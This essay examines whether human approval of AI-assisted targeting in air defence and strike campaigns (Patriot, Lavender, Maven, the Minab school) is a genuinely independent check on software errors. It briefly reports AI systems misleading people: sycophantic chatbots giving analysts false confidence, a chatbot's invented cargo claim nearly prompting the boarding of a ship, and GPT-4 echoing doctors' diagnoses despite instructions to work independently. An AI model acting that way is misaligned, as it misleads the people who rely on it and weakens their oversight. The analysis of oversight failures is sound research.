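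The distinction also affects how to interpret a disappointing trial. If pairs of operators approve 44 percent of wrong recommendations, a commander can't tell from that figure whether to change the incentives or add a radio link. One way to find out is to promise each operator individual feedback. If the rate then drops sharply, the crews had been loafing, but if it barely changes, the picture is probably misleading them.

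Individual feedback is easier to give in an experiment or a drill than in combat. Cymek knew which automation reports were wrong, and an instructor who plants false tracks in a drill knows which ones are false. In combat, a crew may not learn for days whether a track was hostile, if it learns at all. Holding officers individually accountable may also make them approve more shots, if they expect more blame for letting a missile through than for approving a bad shot.

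### The same track at every level of command

Military organizations often add people vertically. An operator in a battery requests permission from a battalion, which may have to ask a higher headquarters. Three approvals look like strong protection. If each level would approve 52 percent of wrong recommendations on its own, as in the example above, multiplying the rates gives

0.52³ ≈ 0.14.

But if all three levels see the same track, they will approve all 20 misleading cases and about 5 of the other 80, for a rate of 0.25. That still assumes nobody loafs, which is optimistic for a chain of command. The operator may think headquarters would not give permission without good reason, while headquarters assumes the operator has studied the track.

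Each level also learns that the level below has approved. A battalion officer could easily treat the operator's approval as new evidence, even if the operator relied only on the software's label. That would be the same mistake as counting the Tornado's missing IFF reply twice, though a person's agreement is probably more convincing than a second missing reply.

A more senior officer's review doesn't make the check independent if it relies on the same evidence. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown worked at battalion level, above the batteries, but still acted on a false track. A battalion with other radars, a list of returning aircraft or a voice link to the aircraft's controllers can correct errors that a battery's crew can't, however careful they are.

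A chain of command can also make people less willing to speak up. A junior operator who doubts a track may say nothing once a senior officer has called it hostile. The Navy found that the Gettysburg's crew lacked "forceful backup", a failure of this kind in which having more people in the room did not lead to more objections.

Adding more levels could eventually make the check less reliable. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who assumed that each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15 percent. Under that assumption, teams of two or three would still do better than one person, but large enough teams would do worse. The right figure for a chain of command is unknown.

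In the example with invented numbers, two people who share a picture approve 33 of 100 wrong recommendations. Adding a third person who examines the same picture 60 percent of the time lowers this to 25. Adding one who instead uses a separate source lowers it to about 16, if that source reveals half of all errors and does so equally often whether or not the shared picture is misleading. This third person catches hardly more errors than each of the other two does individually.

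## What changes when the recommendation comes from a learned model?

A second person with separate evidence can catch errors that everyone looking at the same screen will miss. Learned models make separate evidence more valuable, because an operator can no longer tell from written rules where the software is likely to go wrong. Learned models can also make separate evidence harder to find, because language models now write some of the reports an operator might use to check a recommendation.

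### Rules that people can read

People can read and question written rules, as the British board of inquiry did with Patriot's criteria after the Tornado was lost. An operator who had read those criteria beforehand could have been more suspicious of any alarm near an airfield.

A learned classifier uses millions or even billions of numbers instead of such criteria, and no single one corresponds to a rule like "no IFF reply." Developers can count the classifier's errors on test examples, but they can't read its numbers to find out which other objects it will mislabel. Suppose the training pictures mostly showed enemy trucks on sand and friendly trucks on grass. The classifier could score well just by telling sand from grass, and would then label a friendly truck on a beach as hostile. An operator who studied the picture could catch this mistake, but would not know that trucks on beaches needed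 closer study.

Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that earlier technologies mostly gave people information from which to draw their own conclusions, while AI reaches the verdict itself, faster than anyone can question it or understand its reasoning. The contrast is weaker in air defense, which Summers treats as the closest precedent, because Patriot's written rules also produced verdicts that its crews did not question. Readable criteria make consent more independent only if someone reads them and warns the crews. A learned classifier may also make far fewer wrong recommendations, which lowers *p* even if *q*, the wrong-consent rate, goes up.

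### High confidence in unfamiliar objects

Learned classifiers usually give each answer a confidence score, which an operator could easily mistake for the probability that the answer is right. Suppose a classifier tells missile launchers from trucks by length alone, and every vehicle in its training data was between 6 and 10 meters long. It calculates its confidence that a vehicle is a launcher as

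1 / (1 + e^(−*L*)), where *L* = 2 × (length in meters − 8).

A simple classifier that identifies launchers by length gives a 9-meter launcher a score of 0.88. It gives a 13-meter passenger coach, unlike anything in its training data, 0.99995. The score reflects how far an object lies from the boundary between the two labels, not how closely it resembles the training examples. Real classifiers use many more features, and developers can add a separate test for unfamiliar objects, but the same problem can still occur. A written rule that called every vehicle over 8 meters a launcher would also misidentify the coach, but it would not show the operator a reassuring score of 99.995 percent.

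Operators who are short of time will concentrate on recommendations with low scores. Suppose that 60 of 100 wrong recommendations have low scores and the operators approve 10 percent of them, while the other 40 have high scores and the operators approve 95 percent. They approve 6 + 38 = 44, so *q* is 0.44. The developer then retrains the classifier on more examples of familiar vehicles and eliminates 50 of the 60 low-score errors. The operators now approve 1 + 38 = 39 of the remaining 50, and *q* rises to 0.78 even though they are just as careful as before. The software makes half as many wrong recommendations, but wrong attacks fall by only about a tenth, because the retraining mostly removed errors that the operators would have caught anyway.

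### Mistakes that people share

People often label the examples a classifier learns from, and training then rewards the classifier for repeating their mistakes. If analysts regularly mistake a certain water tanker for a military fuel truck, the classifier will probably do so too, and an operator who learned from the same analysts will agree with it. Berger and colleagues' experiments suggest that people and AI can often make the same errors, even when the people haven't seen the AI's answer.

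Learned classifiers also make mistakes that people would not. Changing a few pixels, or painting a pattern on a roof, can change a classifier's label without changing what a person thinks the picture shows. Consent is most valuable against errors like these, provided the operator sees the picture rather than just a symbol on a map. It is less useful when the software works from thousands of phone records, because a person can't spot an absurd answer by glancing at them.

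Consent may therefore be either more or less independent with a learned model than with written rules.

### Explanations and summaries

Software can also give reasons for a recommendation, perhaps by highlighting part of an image or writing a paragraph. These reasons help an operator catch errors only if they tend to be less convincing when the recommendation is wrong. Suppose 90 percent of recommendations are right, and the software gives a convincing reason for 95 percent of the right ones and 90 percent of the wrong ones. A convincing reason then raises the probability that a recommendation is right from 90 percent to only about 90.5 percent, so an operator has little basis for feeling much surer after reading it.

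Language models probably make this problem worse, because they can write a fluent argument for nearly any conclusion. A February 2026 Princeton paper found that chatbots' "sycophantic" way of speaking gives users false confidence and isolates them within their existing biases, according to Defense One (2026). The paper did not test military analysts, but an analyst who asks a chatbot whether a ship is carrying weapon parts probably suspects that it is, and a sycophantic answer could give the analyst false confidence in that suspicion.

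A language model that summarizes intelligence creates a different difficulty, because its output looks like evidence rather than a recommendation.

The data processing inequality applies here too, so an approver who reads only the model's report can't recover anything about the target that the report leaves out. If the report contains an invented detail, the approver may be unable to notice it without opening the documents. Someone who reads a two-page report may feel they have examined the evidence when they have seen only a longer version of the recommendation.

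### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known allegation of hasty approval concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli army reportedly used early in the Gaza war to mark people as suspected Hamas members. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published the allegation in 2024, based on interviews with unnamed intelligence officers. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) summarizes the allegation as being that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's recommendations, despite evidence that it made errors as much as 10 percent of the time.

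According to the officers, approvers spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They could have looked at the intelligence behind the recommendation, but nobody required them to. If this is accurate, the check could catch only one kind of mistake. Suppose Lavender marked 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 5 of those 100 were women. Approvers who checked nothing else would stop 5 wrong recommendations and approve 95, so *q* would be 0.95. (The reported 10 percent is neither *p* nor *q*. It is the share of Lavender's recommendations that were wrong.)

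The Israeli army denied the allegation. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two sides disagree about whether an independent check took place. A count of how many marked people the analysts rejected, and why, would help settle this, but neither side appears to have published one.

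A Patriot crew may have only seconds to decide because a missile could be about to hit them. There is usually no such deadline when the target is a person at home, so if approvers really did spend 20 seconds on each name, it was probably because they had so many names to get through.

### How many approvals fit into an hour

If *n* people review targets at the same time and *r* recommendations arrive each hour, the average time for each is

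*n* × 3,600 / *r* seconds.

A person who spends 20 seconds on each recommendation can review 180 an hour. The 2026 campaign against Iran had fewer targets per hour, but many more than one careful reviewer could handle. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within about a month. The table shows the average review time if reviewers work without a break and keep pace with the strikes. The last row is hypothetical.

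| Targets | Per hour | One reviewer | Ten reviewers | Fifty reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in 24 hours | 42 | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 13,000 in 30 days | 18 | 3.3 minutes | 33 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 in 24 hours | 417 | 9 seconds | 86 seconds | 7 minutes |

The actual times could have been longer or shorter. The military can review fixed targets long before a war starts, which allows more time for each. But reviewers also spend time on targets they reject, and a count of strikes leaves those out. The number of people who approved targets in Iran does not appear to be public.

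The same formula gives how many reviewers a thorough check would need. If it takes ten minutes to find a recent satellite image of a building and compare it with an older one, 42 targets an hour would require seven reviewers per shift, or 21 over three shifts. Software that produces targets ten times faster would raise that total to 210, unless it also speeds up the comparison.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on September 16, 2026, raised similar concerns. They said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none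 from the Pentagon or a defense contractor. The witnesses offered informed criticism and were not reporting the findings of an investigation.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Newsweek that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. If a military does this without adding reviewers, *r* increases but *n* does not, so reviewers give each target less attention.

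### Maven and the Minab school

The main American targeting software in the Iran war was the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a program that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps personnel rank them. Planning that used to take hours or days now takes minutes.

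Maven also uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, but accounts of Claude's role differ. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarizing documents. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, cites several sources who said that Claude and similar tools flagged potential targets for commanders. CBS News reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* that two sources confirmed the military had used Claude in the attack, but that the Pentagon had not said exactly how. The difference matters for independence because a reviewer can check a bad target suggestion against accurate documents, but a bad summary corrupts the evidence that the reviewer would use.

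On the first day of the war, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. News outlets reported that investigators' preliminary findings pointed to an American strike. The US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility in September, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*.

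The best-supported explanation is that American databases still listed the building as part of a military site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times afterward, but nobody updated the database.

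According to Albergotti's sources, the compound was probably on a target list the military had compiled over decades, and reviewers would normally have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Unless they compared old and new satellite images, they would have had little reason to doubt the record. Nobody has published how long they spent on this target.

Reviewers could have used other sources. Newer images showed added walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search or a list of Iranian businesses would have turned up the school. Reviewers could also have asked for software to compare the images in detail, but it is unclear whether anyone did. The Decoder reports that it is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. Members of Congress asked whether a person had verified the target, and Military Times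 reported that they were still waiting for an official explanation. Any checks that were made did not stop the strike.

AI's part in the error is less clear. In March, Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, blamed the analysts who built the target list. Albergotti argued AI would probably not have made this mistake. A later Bloomberg investigation, which relied on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, attributed a larger role to AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, retells Bloomberg's findings. Its headline names only AI as a cause, but its text lists overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts.

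According to this account, some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not for Minab. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

The two accounts are compatible. People let the record go out of date, and Maven may then have made it easier to act on the record without checking it. Neither account establishes that a model chose the school or mislabeled an image of it, so the strike is not a confirmed example of a learned classifier's error. It looks like a common-cause failure, because the software and the reviewers seem to have relied on the same old record. If the staff were counting on Maven to find bad data while Palantir considered that somebody else's job, both were relying on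 a check that nobody was doing.

The staff cuts may have removed a more independent check. Erfan reports that the Pentagon had reduced Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one, and that no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site. At the pace of the first day's strikes, one person reviewing every target would have had less than a minute and a half for each.

After the strike, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Palantir added a function to Maven that reexamines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The function could have caught the Minab error with access to the 2019 note or recent images, but not with the official record alone.

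Connecting more databases to Maven would make such information easier to find. But Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyze data. Replacing them could make errors harder to notice, because conflicting information about a building from two separate systems can alert someone to a problem.

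### A report on a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials discovered that the report was wrong. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

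*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the ship, using intelligence related to its cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary analysis.

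The officers planning the operation therefore saw a conventional report on the cargo. How long they had to assess it is unclear, but *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026) reports that officials found the error shortly before the planned boarding. They also had another source, the underlying intelligence, and stopped the operation once they looked at it closely. Keating notes that CNN's account does not fully explain how they discovered the error.

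This was a plan to board a ship, not a request for consent to fire, but the problem was similar. The officials probably could not have found the mistake by reading the finished report more carefully. They had to go back to the material behind it, and they had time because a boarding takes far longer to prepare than a missile launch. A Patriot crew with under a minute to decide could not have traced a claim back through two uses of AI.

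An error like this could also seem independently confirmed. If other analysts had cited the report, an officer might have found three documents that agreed about the cargo without realizing that all three relied on one chatbot answer. According to Schuler, CNN found that the military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

The story relies on four anonymous sources, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that Central Command did not immediately comment. In one source's judgment, the report "almost started a war." CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

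Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who didn't ask where their data came from. But in her view, AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of the data's origin.

### The military's case

Militaries that use these systems say that people still make the decisions. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, acknowledged that his forces had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets, but insisted that humans had approved the Minab strike. The Israeli army made the stronger claim that its analysts examined targets independently. Cooper's statement establishes who had authority over the strike, but not whether that person could realistically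 have learned that the building was a school.

A better argument for AI is that it can improve identification. Albergotti points out that it can process much more information than a human-led system and might have found the school. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing records with services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious ones for people to review.

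People can also agree and be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. He thinks that AI might have helped by comparing the sensor data and flagging contradictions, though he opposes letting it make the decision.

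Ramos describes software that checks a human judgment, not software that produces a recommendation for a person to approve. The same military could use both, but success with the first kind would not show that people are good at reviewing recommendations from the second. An analyst who has already concluded that a building is a barracks may benefit from an alert that a map marks it as a school. If the software instead identifies the building as a barracks for the analyst to approve, the analyst has to think of checking the map.

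There is little public evidence that AI has made targeting more accurate in practice. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after its introduction, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. This does not show that AI caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed. Even a clear fall in civilian deaths would not show that human approval had become a better check, because the software could have improved while people went on approving most of its remaining mistakes.

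## What would make consent more independent, and at what cost?

An operator may repeat the software's mistake because both relied on the same misleading data, because the recommendation was persuasive, or because the operator barely looked. Each problem has its own remedies, but most take time, and many make a crew somewhat less likely to fire at a real missile.

### A second kind of sensor

The American system for warning of a nuclear attack uses satellites to detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust and ground radars to detect the missile's echo. Specialists call confirmation by these two physically different methods "dual phenomenology," according to Washington Monthly, which adds that Russia does not reliably have it. Sunlight that resembles a rocket plume in satellite data produces no radar echo, and radio interference that creates a false radar track gives off no heat. A second infrared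 satellite would be a weaker check, because both satellites would detect the heat of a jet's afterburner.

Satellite warning could show a Patriot crew that a ballistic missile track is false, like the one that led to the F/A-18 shootdown, because there was no launch to detect. It would have helped the Tornado much less, because a real aircraft was flying toward the battery. A second sensor helps with a misidentified aircraft only if it can tell a jet from a missile, as a camera might in clear weather.

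If the crew may fire only when both sensors agree, it can't fire at a missile that either sensor misses. Suppose each sensor detects 95 percent of missiles and their misses are independent. Both will then detect the same missile about 90 percent of the time (0.95² ≈ 0.90), so the share of missed missiles nearly doubles, from 5 percent with one sensor to about 10 percent.

Waiting for the second sensor also takes time. Nuclear warning allows for this, but Patriot engagements usually don't. War on the Rocks describes a timetable that allows 25 minutes for detection, assessment and the president's decision, and five more for the launch sequence. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly redacted American document from 2011 on these procedures, which a newer version may have replaced. Commanders facing shorter-range missiles followed a different policy,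 called "assured" warning, which accepted more false reports in order to warn faster.

### Information the software does not have

Flight plans, tracks from other radars and reports from air traffic controllers can help identify friendly aircraft that a second sensor would not recognize. A list of returning jets might have saved the Tornado. This information does not help with an aircraft that has strayed from its planned route, and it can do harm when it is out of date, as it did on the Gettysburg, where people wrongly believed that all friendly jets had landed.

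An operator can read a list in a few seconds, but someone must install and maintain the data link that brings it to the console. An analyst at another site could investigate a strange track more thoroughly, but staffing that post around the clock takes at least five people on 40-hour weeks. The analyst should also reach a conclusion before hearing the software's. In the aircraft experiment at West Point, Kahn and colleagues found that cadets changed their answers about as often on a human analyst's advice as on an AI's, so an analyst who only repeated the software's label would probably be just as persuasive as the software.

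A developer may prefer to feed the extra information into the software. Jamestown Foundation warns that China's interest in merging data from different sensors, and its optimism that AI can recognize false alarms, could undermine dual phenomenology there. But merging can stop as many errors as keeping the source separate. Suppose a second source exposes 50 of every 100 wrong recommendations. The software could use it to withhold those 50, or an operator who always checked it could refuse them. Merging is better when operators forget to check the source, and keeping it separate is better when the software might misread it. But the developer can't credit the same source with lowering both *p*, the rate of wrong recommendations, and *q*, the wrong-consent rate.

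### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that make people think before they accept an answer. Medicine and aviation used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose long before AI, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) explains.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Some saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. The table covers only the questions on which the AI was wrong.

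| How people got the AI's suggestion | Followed the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 64% | 8% |
| After a forcing step | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The forcing steps undid a little under half the damage from the wrong suggestions. The three steps did not differ significantly, so a 30-second wait may work about as well as answering first. People liked the most effective designs least, and a crew that finds a step irritating may look for ways around it.

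Answering first helps much less if people can change their answer after seeing the machine's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 people read witness statements in three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. In one case, an AI's assessment contradicted the witnesses. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66.2 percent were right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who judged it afterward. But when the first group saw the assessment and could confirm or change their answer, the share who were right fell to 43.2 percent. At the same step, 34.2 percent of the other group were right, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

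But few people fully adopted the AI's mistake: 10 of the 74 who had answered first and 15 of the other 76. Nearly half of the participants settled on "medium." An air defense operator who becomes unsure can still withhold consent in semi-automatic mode, so such a shift would not necessarily result in a friendly aircraft being shot down.

Experts also move toward a machine's answer after giving their own. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had already made an estimate revised it about halfway toward the AI's, and the effect was stronger under time pressure.

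A first judgment therefore protects aircraft best if it is binding. The weapon could then fire only if the operator's first answer and the software's recommendation were both "hostile," and the operator could not change a "friendly" answer after seeing the recommendation. In the earlier example, operators approve 35 percent of wrong recommendations but would misjudge only 20 percent of the same aircraft without seeing a recommendation. A binding first judgment would lower *q* from 0.35 to 0.20, but no further.

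Operators who judge before seeing a machine's recommendation cannot use it to correct their own mistakes. In the two cases where Agudo and colleagues' AI was right, 35.1 percent of the people who judged before seeing its assessments got both cases right, compared with 63.2 percent of those who judged afterward. For a Patriot crew, some of those uncorrected mistakes would mean letting missiles through.

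Answering first is also slower. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave people logic puzzles with a 60-second timer on each. People who answered before seeing the AI's answer took 56 seconds per puzzle, and people who saw it immediately took 39. When the AI's answer was wrong or second-best, those who answered first gave the same answer 42 percent of the time, and the others did so 56 percent of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same. In a second experiment with 316 people, time pressure made those who saw the AI's answer immediately more likely to repeat its mistakes.

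The software should not receive the operator's answer before making its recommendation either, at least if the software includes a language model. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 as a diagnostic partner. The doctors scored 85 percent when the model went first and 82 percent when they went first, which was not a significant difference. But the order affected the model's output. The model was told to analyze each case independently, yet in 48 percent of the sampled cases where it had received a doctor's three diagnoses, its own list included all three. When the model went first, the overlap was complete in only 3 percent of cases. If such a model receives an operator's suspicion before making a recommendation, the recommendation may repeat that suspicion.

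### Getting operators to look

Individual feedback and drills with planted false alarms are meant for operators who don't examine the track. The experiments on crews suggest that both can help, but neither can reveal an error that the screen doesn't show. A general warning about AI error seems to be a poor substitute. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified samples of dark and light cells. On the samples where a simulated AI gave wrong advice, people who had been warned about its errors misclassified 32 percent, compared with 35 percent for people who hadn't been warned and 4 percent for people without the AI.

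Drills don't lengthen an engagement, but they take up training time, and their benefit is lost when trained operators leave. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened Patriot training since the shootdowns, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Drills full of false alarms could also make a crew too reluctant to fire, so instructors would need to mix in simulated missile attacks and count how many times the crew refused to fire at them.

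A less demanding precaution is to make the operator act twice. Under the 2011 procedures that Hayes describes, operators in the warning system for shorter-range missiles had to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before sending a report. This helps prevent accidental releases, but it doesn't stop an operator who is acting on a false belief. A site commander could drop the second action in a crisis or war.

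### A second model

A developer could also add a second classifier, so that the operator receives a recommendation only when both agree. This takes almost no time and needs few extra staff. It would catch errors that only one model makes, but not errors caused by the sensor or by mislabeled examples that both models were trained on.

Models from different companies also often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when their designs and developers differed.

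Later studies found much the same. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found an average of 0.43 for models from six labs, though on only 41 questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found the highest average, 0.77, for the forecasting errors of models from three labs. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. This lower correlation is a reason to want several people rather than several models, but it doesn't show how closely human errors follow a model's.

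Adding many more models helps little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between models' errors in estimating quantities. At that correlation, 30 answers contain about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a whole panel of models agreed on a wrong answer to four of 198 questions, each time because the models shared a convention or rule of thumb.

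A less accurate second model may be the most useful. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and weaker ones with downloadable weights. Putting their averages into the earlier correlation formula gives a rough comparison of two possible checkers for a model that errs 8 percent of the time.

| Checker | Its own error rate | Share of the first model's errors it catches | Share of the first model's correct answers it disputes |
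|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 8% | 40% | 4% |
| A weaker model | 34% | 55% | 33% |

The weaker model catches more errors because it gets different questions wrong. But if a crew could fire only when both models agreed, the weaker one would also block a third of the correct recommendations, which is too many for any missile defense.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns language models that answer written questions, and radar classifiers may behave differently. A second classifier with its own sensor and separately labeled examples should be more independent of the first than one that shares them. But shared parts are easy to overlook. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two supposedly independent checks on a satellite catalogue that imported the same table of constants, so comparing their results could never reveal an error in the table. Two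 classifiers that share a library of missile profiles would have the same weakness.

### What fits into one minute

Suppose a crew has 60 seconds between the software's classification of a track and the last useful moment to launch. By Bertuccelli's rough figure, selecting a launcher and loading data into the missile takes 20 of those seconds, which leaves 40 for judgment. The times in the table are guesses for illustration.

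| Measure | Time | Fits into 40 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Second model | 1 second | Yes |
| Operator's judgment before the label appears | 15 seconds | Yes |
| Look at the flight list and satellite launch warnings | 10 seconds | Yes |
| Fixed wait | 30 seconds | Yes, but only with the second model |
| Call to an outside controller | 60 seconds | No |

The first three measures together take 26 seconds, leaving 14 to compare the results and decide. Satellite warnings fit because a satellite can detect a launch well before the missile comes within range of the battery's radar, so the report may already be on the console if the data link works. An assistant could also gain time by calling the controller as soon as an unknown aircraft appears, without waiting for the software to label it hostile.

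To estimate the benefit, take the earlier operator who approves 52 of 100 wrong recommendations. In 20 of them the picture would fool anyone, and the operator examines only 60 percent of the other 80. Suppose that judging first raises this share to 75 percent. The operator then approves

20 + 80 × 0.25 = 40.

If the flight list and launch warnings expose half of these, 20 remain. Suppose the new steps also make the crew refuse to fire at an extra 10 percent of real missiles.

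Whether these steps are worthwhile depends on the amount of friendly traffic. In the earlier example with nine missiles and light friendly traffic, the software raised 8.91 true alarms and 0.41 false ones. The new steps would save 0.41 × 0.32 ≈ 0.13 friendly aircraft on average and let about 0.9 more missiles through, which is a bad trade-off. With heavy traffic and 10 false alarms, they would save 3.2 aircraft and still let about 0.9 more missiles through. A commander might want these steps when many friendly jets are returning but not when there are few.

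### When the outside check is too slow

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force required its own controllers to approve every Patriot shot. A controller could have known about the returning Tornado, or asked whether any other radar had detected the supposed ballistic missile, but often could not have answered a request to fire before a real missile arrived.

If the restriction had applied from the first day of the war and approval had never come in time, the three airmen who died would have survived, but all nine ballistic missiles would have gone unopposed. One missile hitting a crowded base could have killed many more than three people.

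A narrower rule could require outside approval for everything except tracks labeled as ballistic missiles. It would have covered the Tornado, though a controller would have had only about a minute to respond. It would not have helped the F/A-18, because the software falsely reported a ballistic missile, which would have removed the need for approval. Any rule that relaxes the check for certain labels gives up protection whenever the software wrongly applies one of them.

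An outside check also needs a rule for what the crew may do when it gets no answer. If the crew must hold fire, a broken radio leaves the battery defenseless, but if it may fire, the check disappears when communications fail, roughly as Iran's account of Flight PS752 describes.

### Saturation attacks

The strongest argument against more human checking is that it can lead to more deaths than it prevents. Hawley accepts automatic mode for a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 missiles arrive within two minutes and the crew spends 30 seconds on each. The crew can approve four launches, and the other 26 missiles go unopposed. If interceptors would have stopped 80 percent of those 26, and each missile that gets through kills two people on average, the checking leads to about 42 deaths. Automatic mode would have to shoot down 21 friendly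 two-seat jets, killing everyone aboard, to do as much harm.

More staff could reduce the loss, but checking all 30 missiles at that pace would take eight operators, each with a console. One operator could approve the whole group with a single action, but without judging each track. Automatic mode seems the right choice for an attack like this, particularly if commanders have already moved friendly aircraft out of the area.

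The decision to switch modes then becomes the main human check, and a false alarm could trigger the switch. Interference that creates one false ballistic missile track might create twenty, and a commander who saw twenty missiles approaching would have strong reason to switch to automatic. The evidence for switching should therefore come from outside the battery's radar, for example from satellite launch warnings. A commander makes this decision once per attack rather than once per missile, so there may be time for a check that would be too slow for individual shots.

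## How can a test measure whether consent is independent?

An ordinary weapons trial reveals little about how often crews approve wrong recommendations, because the software makes so few wrong ones. Suppose a trial produces 200 recommendations to attack, of which 195 are right and 5 are wrong. A crew that approves all 200 without looking is right 97.5 percent of the time. Refusing all five wrong ones is the best a crew could do, but a crew that normally approves 45 percent of wrong recommendations would still manage it about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

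Counting wrong attacks doesn't show how often operators consent to wrong recommendations. If 3,000 friendly aircraft fly past and the weapon attacks none of them, the evaluator can be fairly confident that *p* × *q* is below 0.001. But the only reason may be that the software made few or no wrong recommendations. The wrong-consent rate, *q*, could be 1, and nobody would notice until jamming or an unfamiliar aircraft made the software less reliable.

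Asking the operators is no substitute either. Hawley found that the Army never tested whether Patriot operators could compensate for misclassified tracks, and he criticized testers for relying on questionnaires to assess how operators affected the system's performance. Operators who are new to a system's functions often "don't know what they don't know." Hawley borrows the term "hollow test" for a test that satisfies the requirement to hold one but from which nobody learns anything about the system. A trial without wrong recommendations is hollow in this sense as a test of consent, even if it measures the missile's performance well.

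### Planting wrong recommendations

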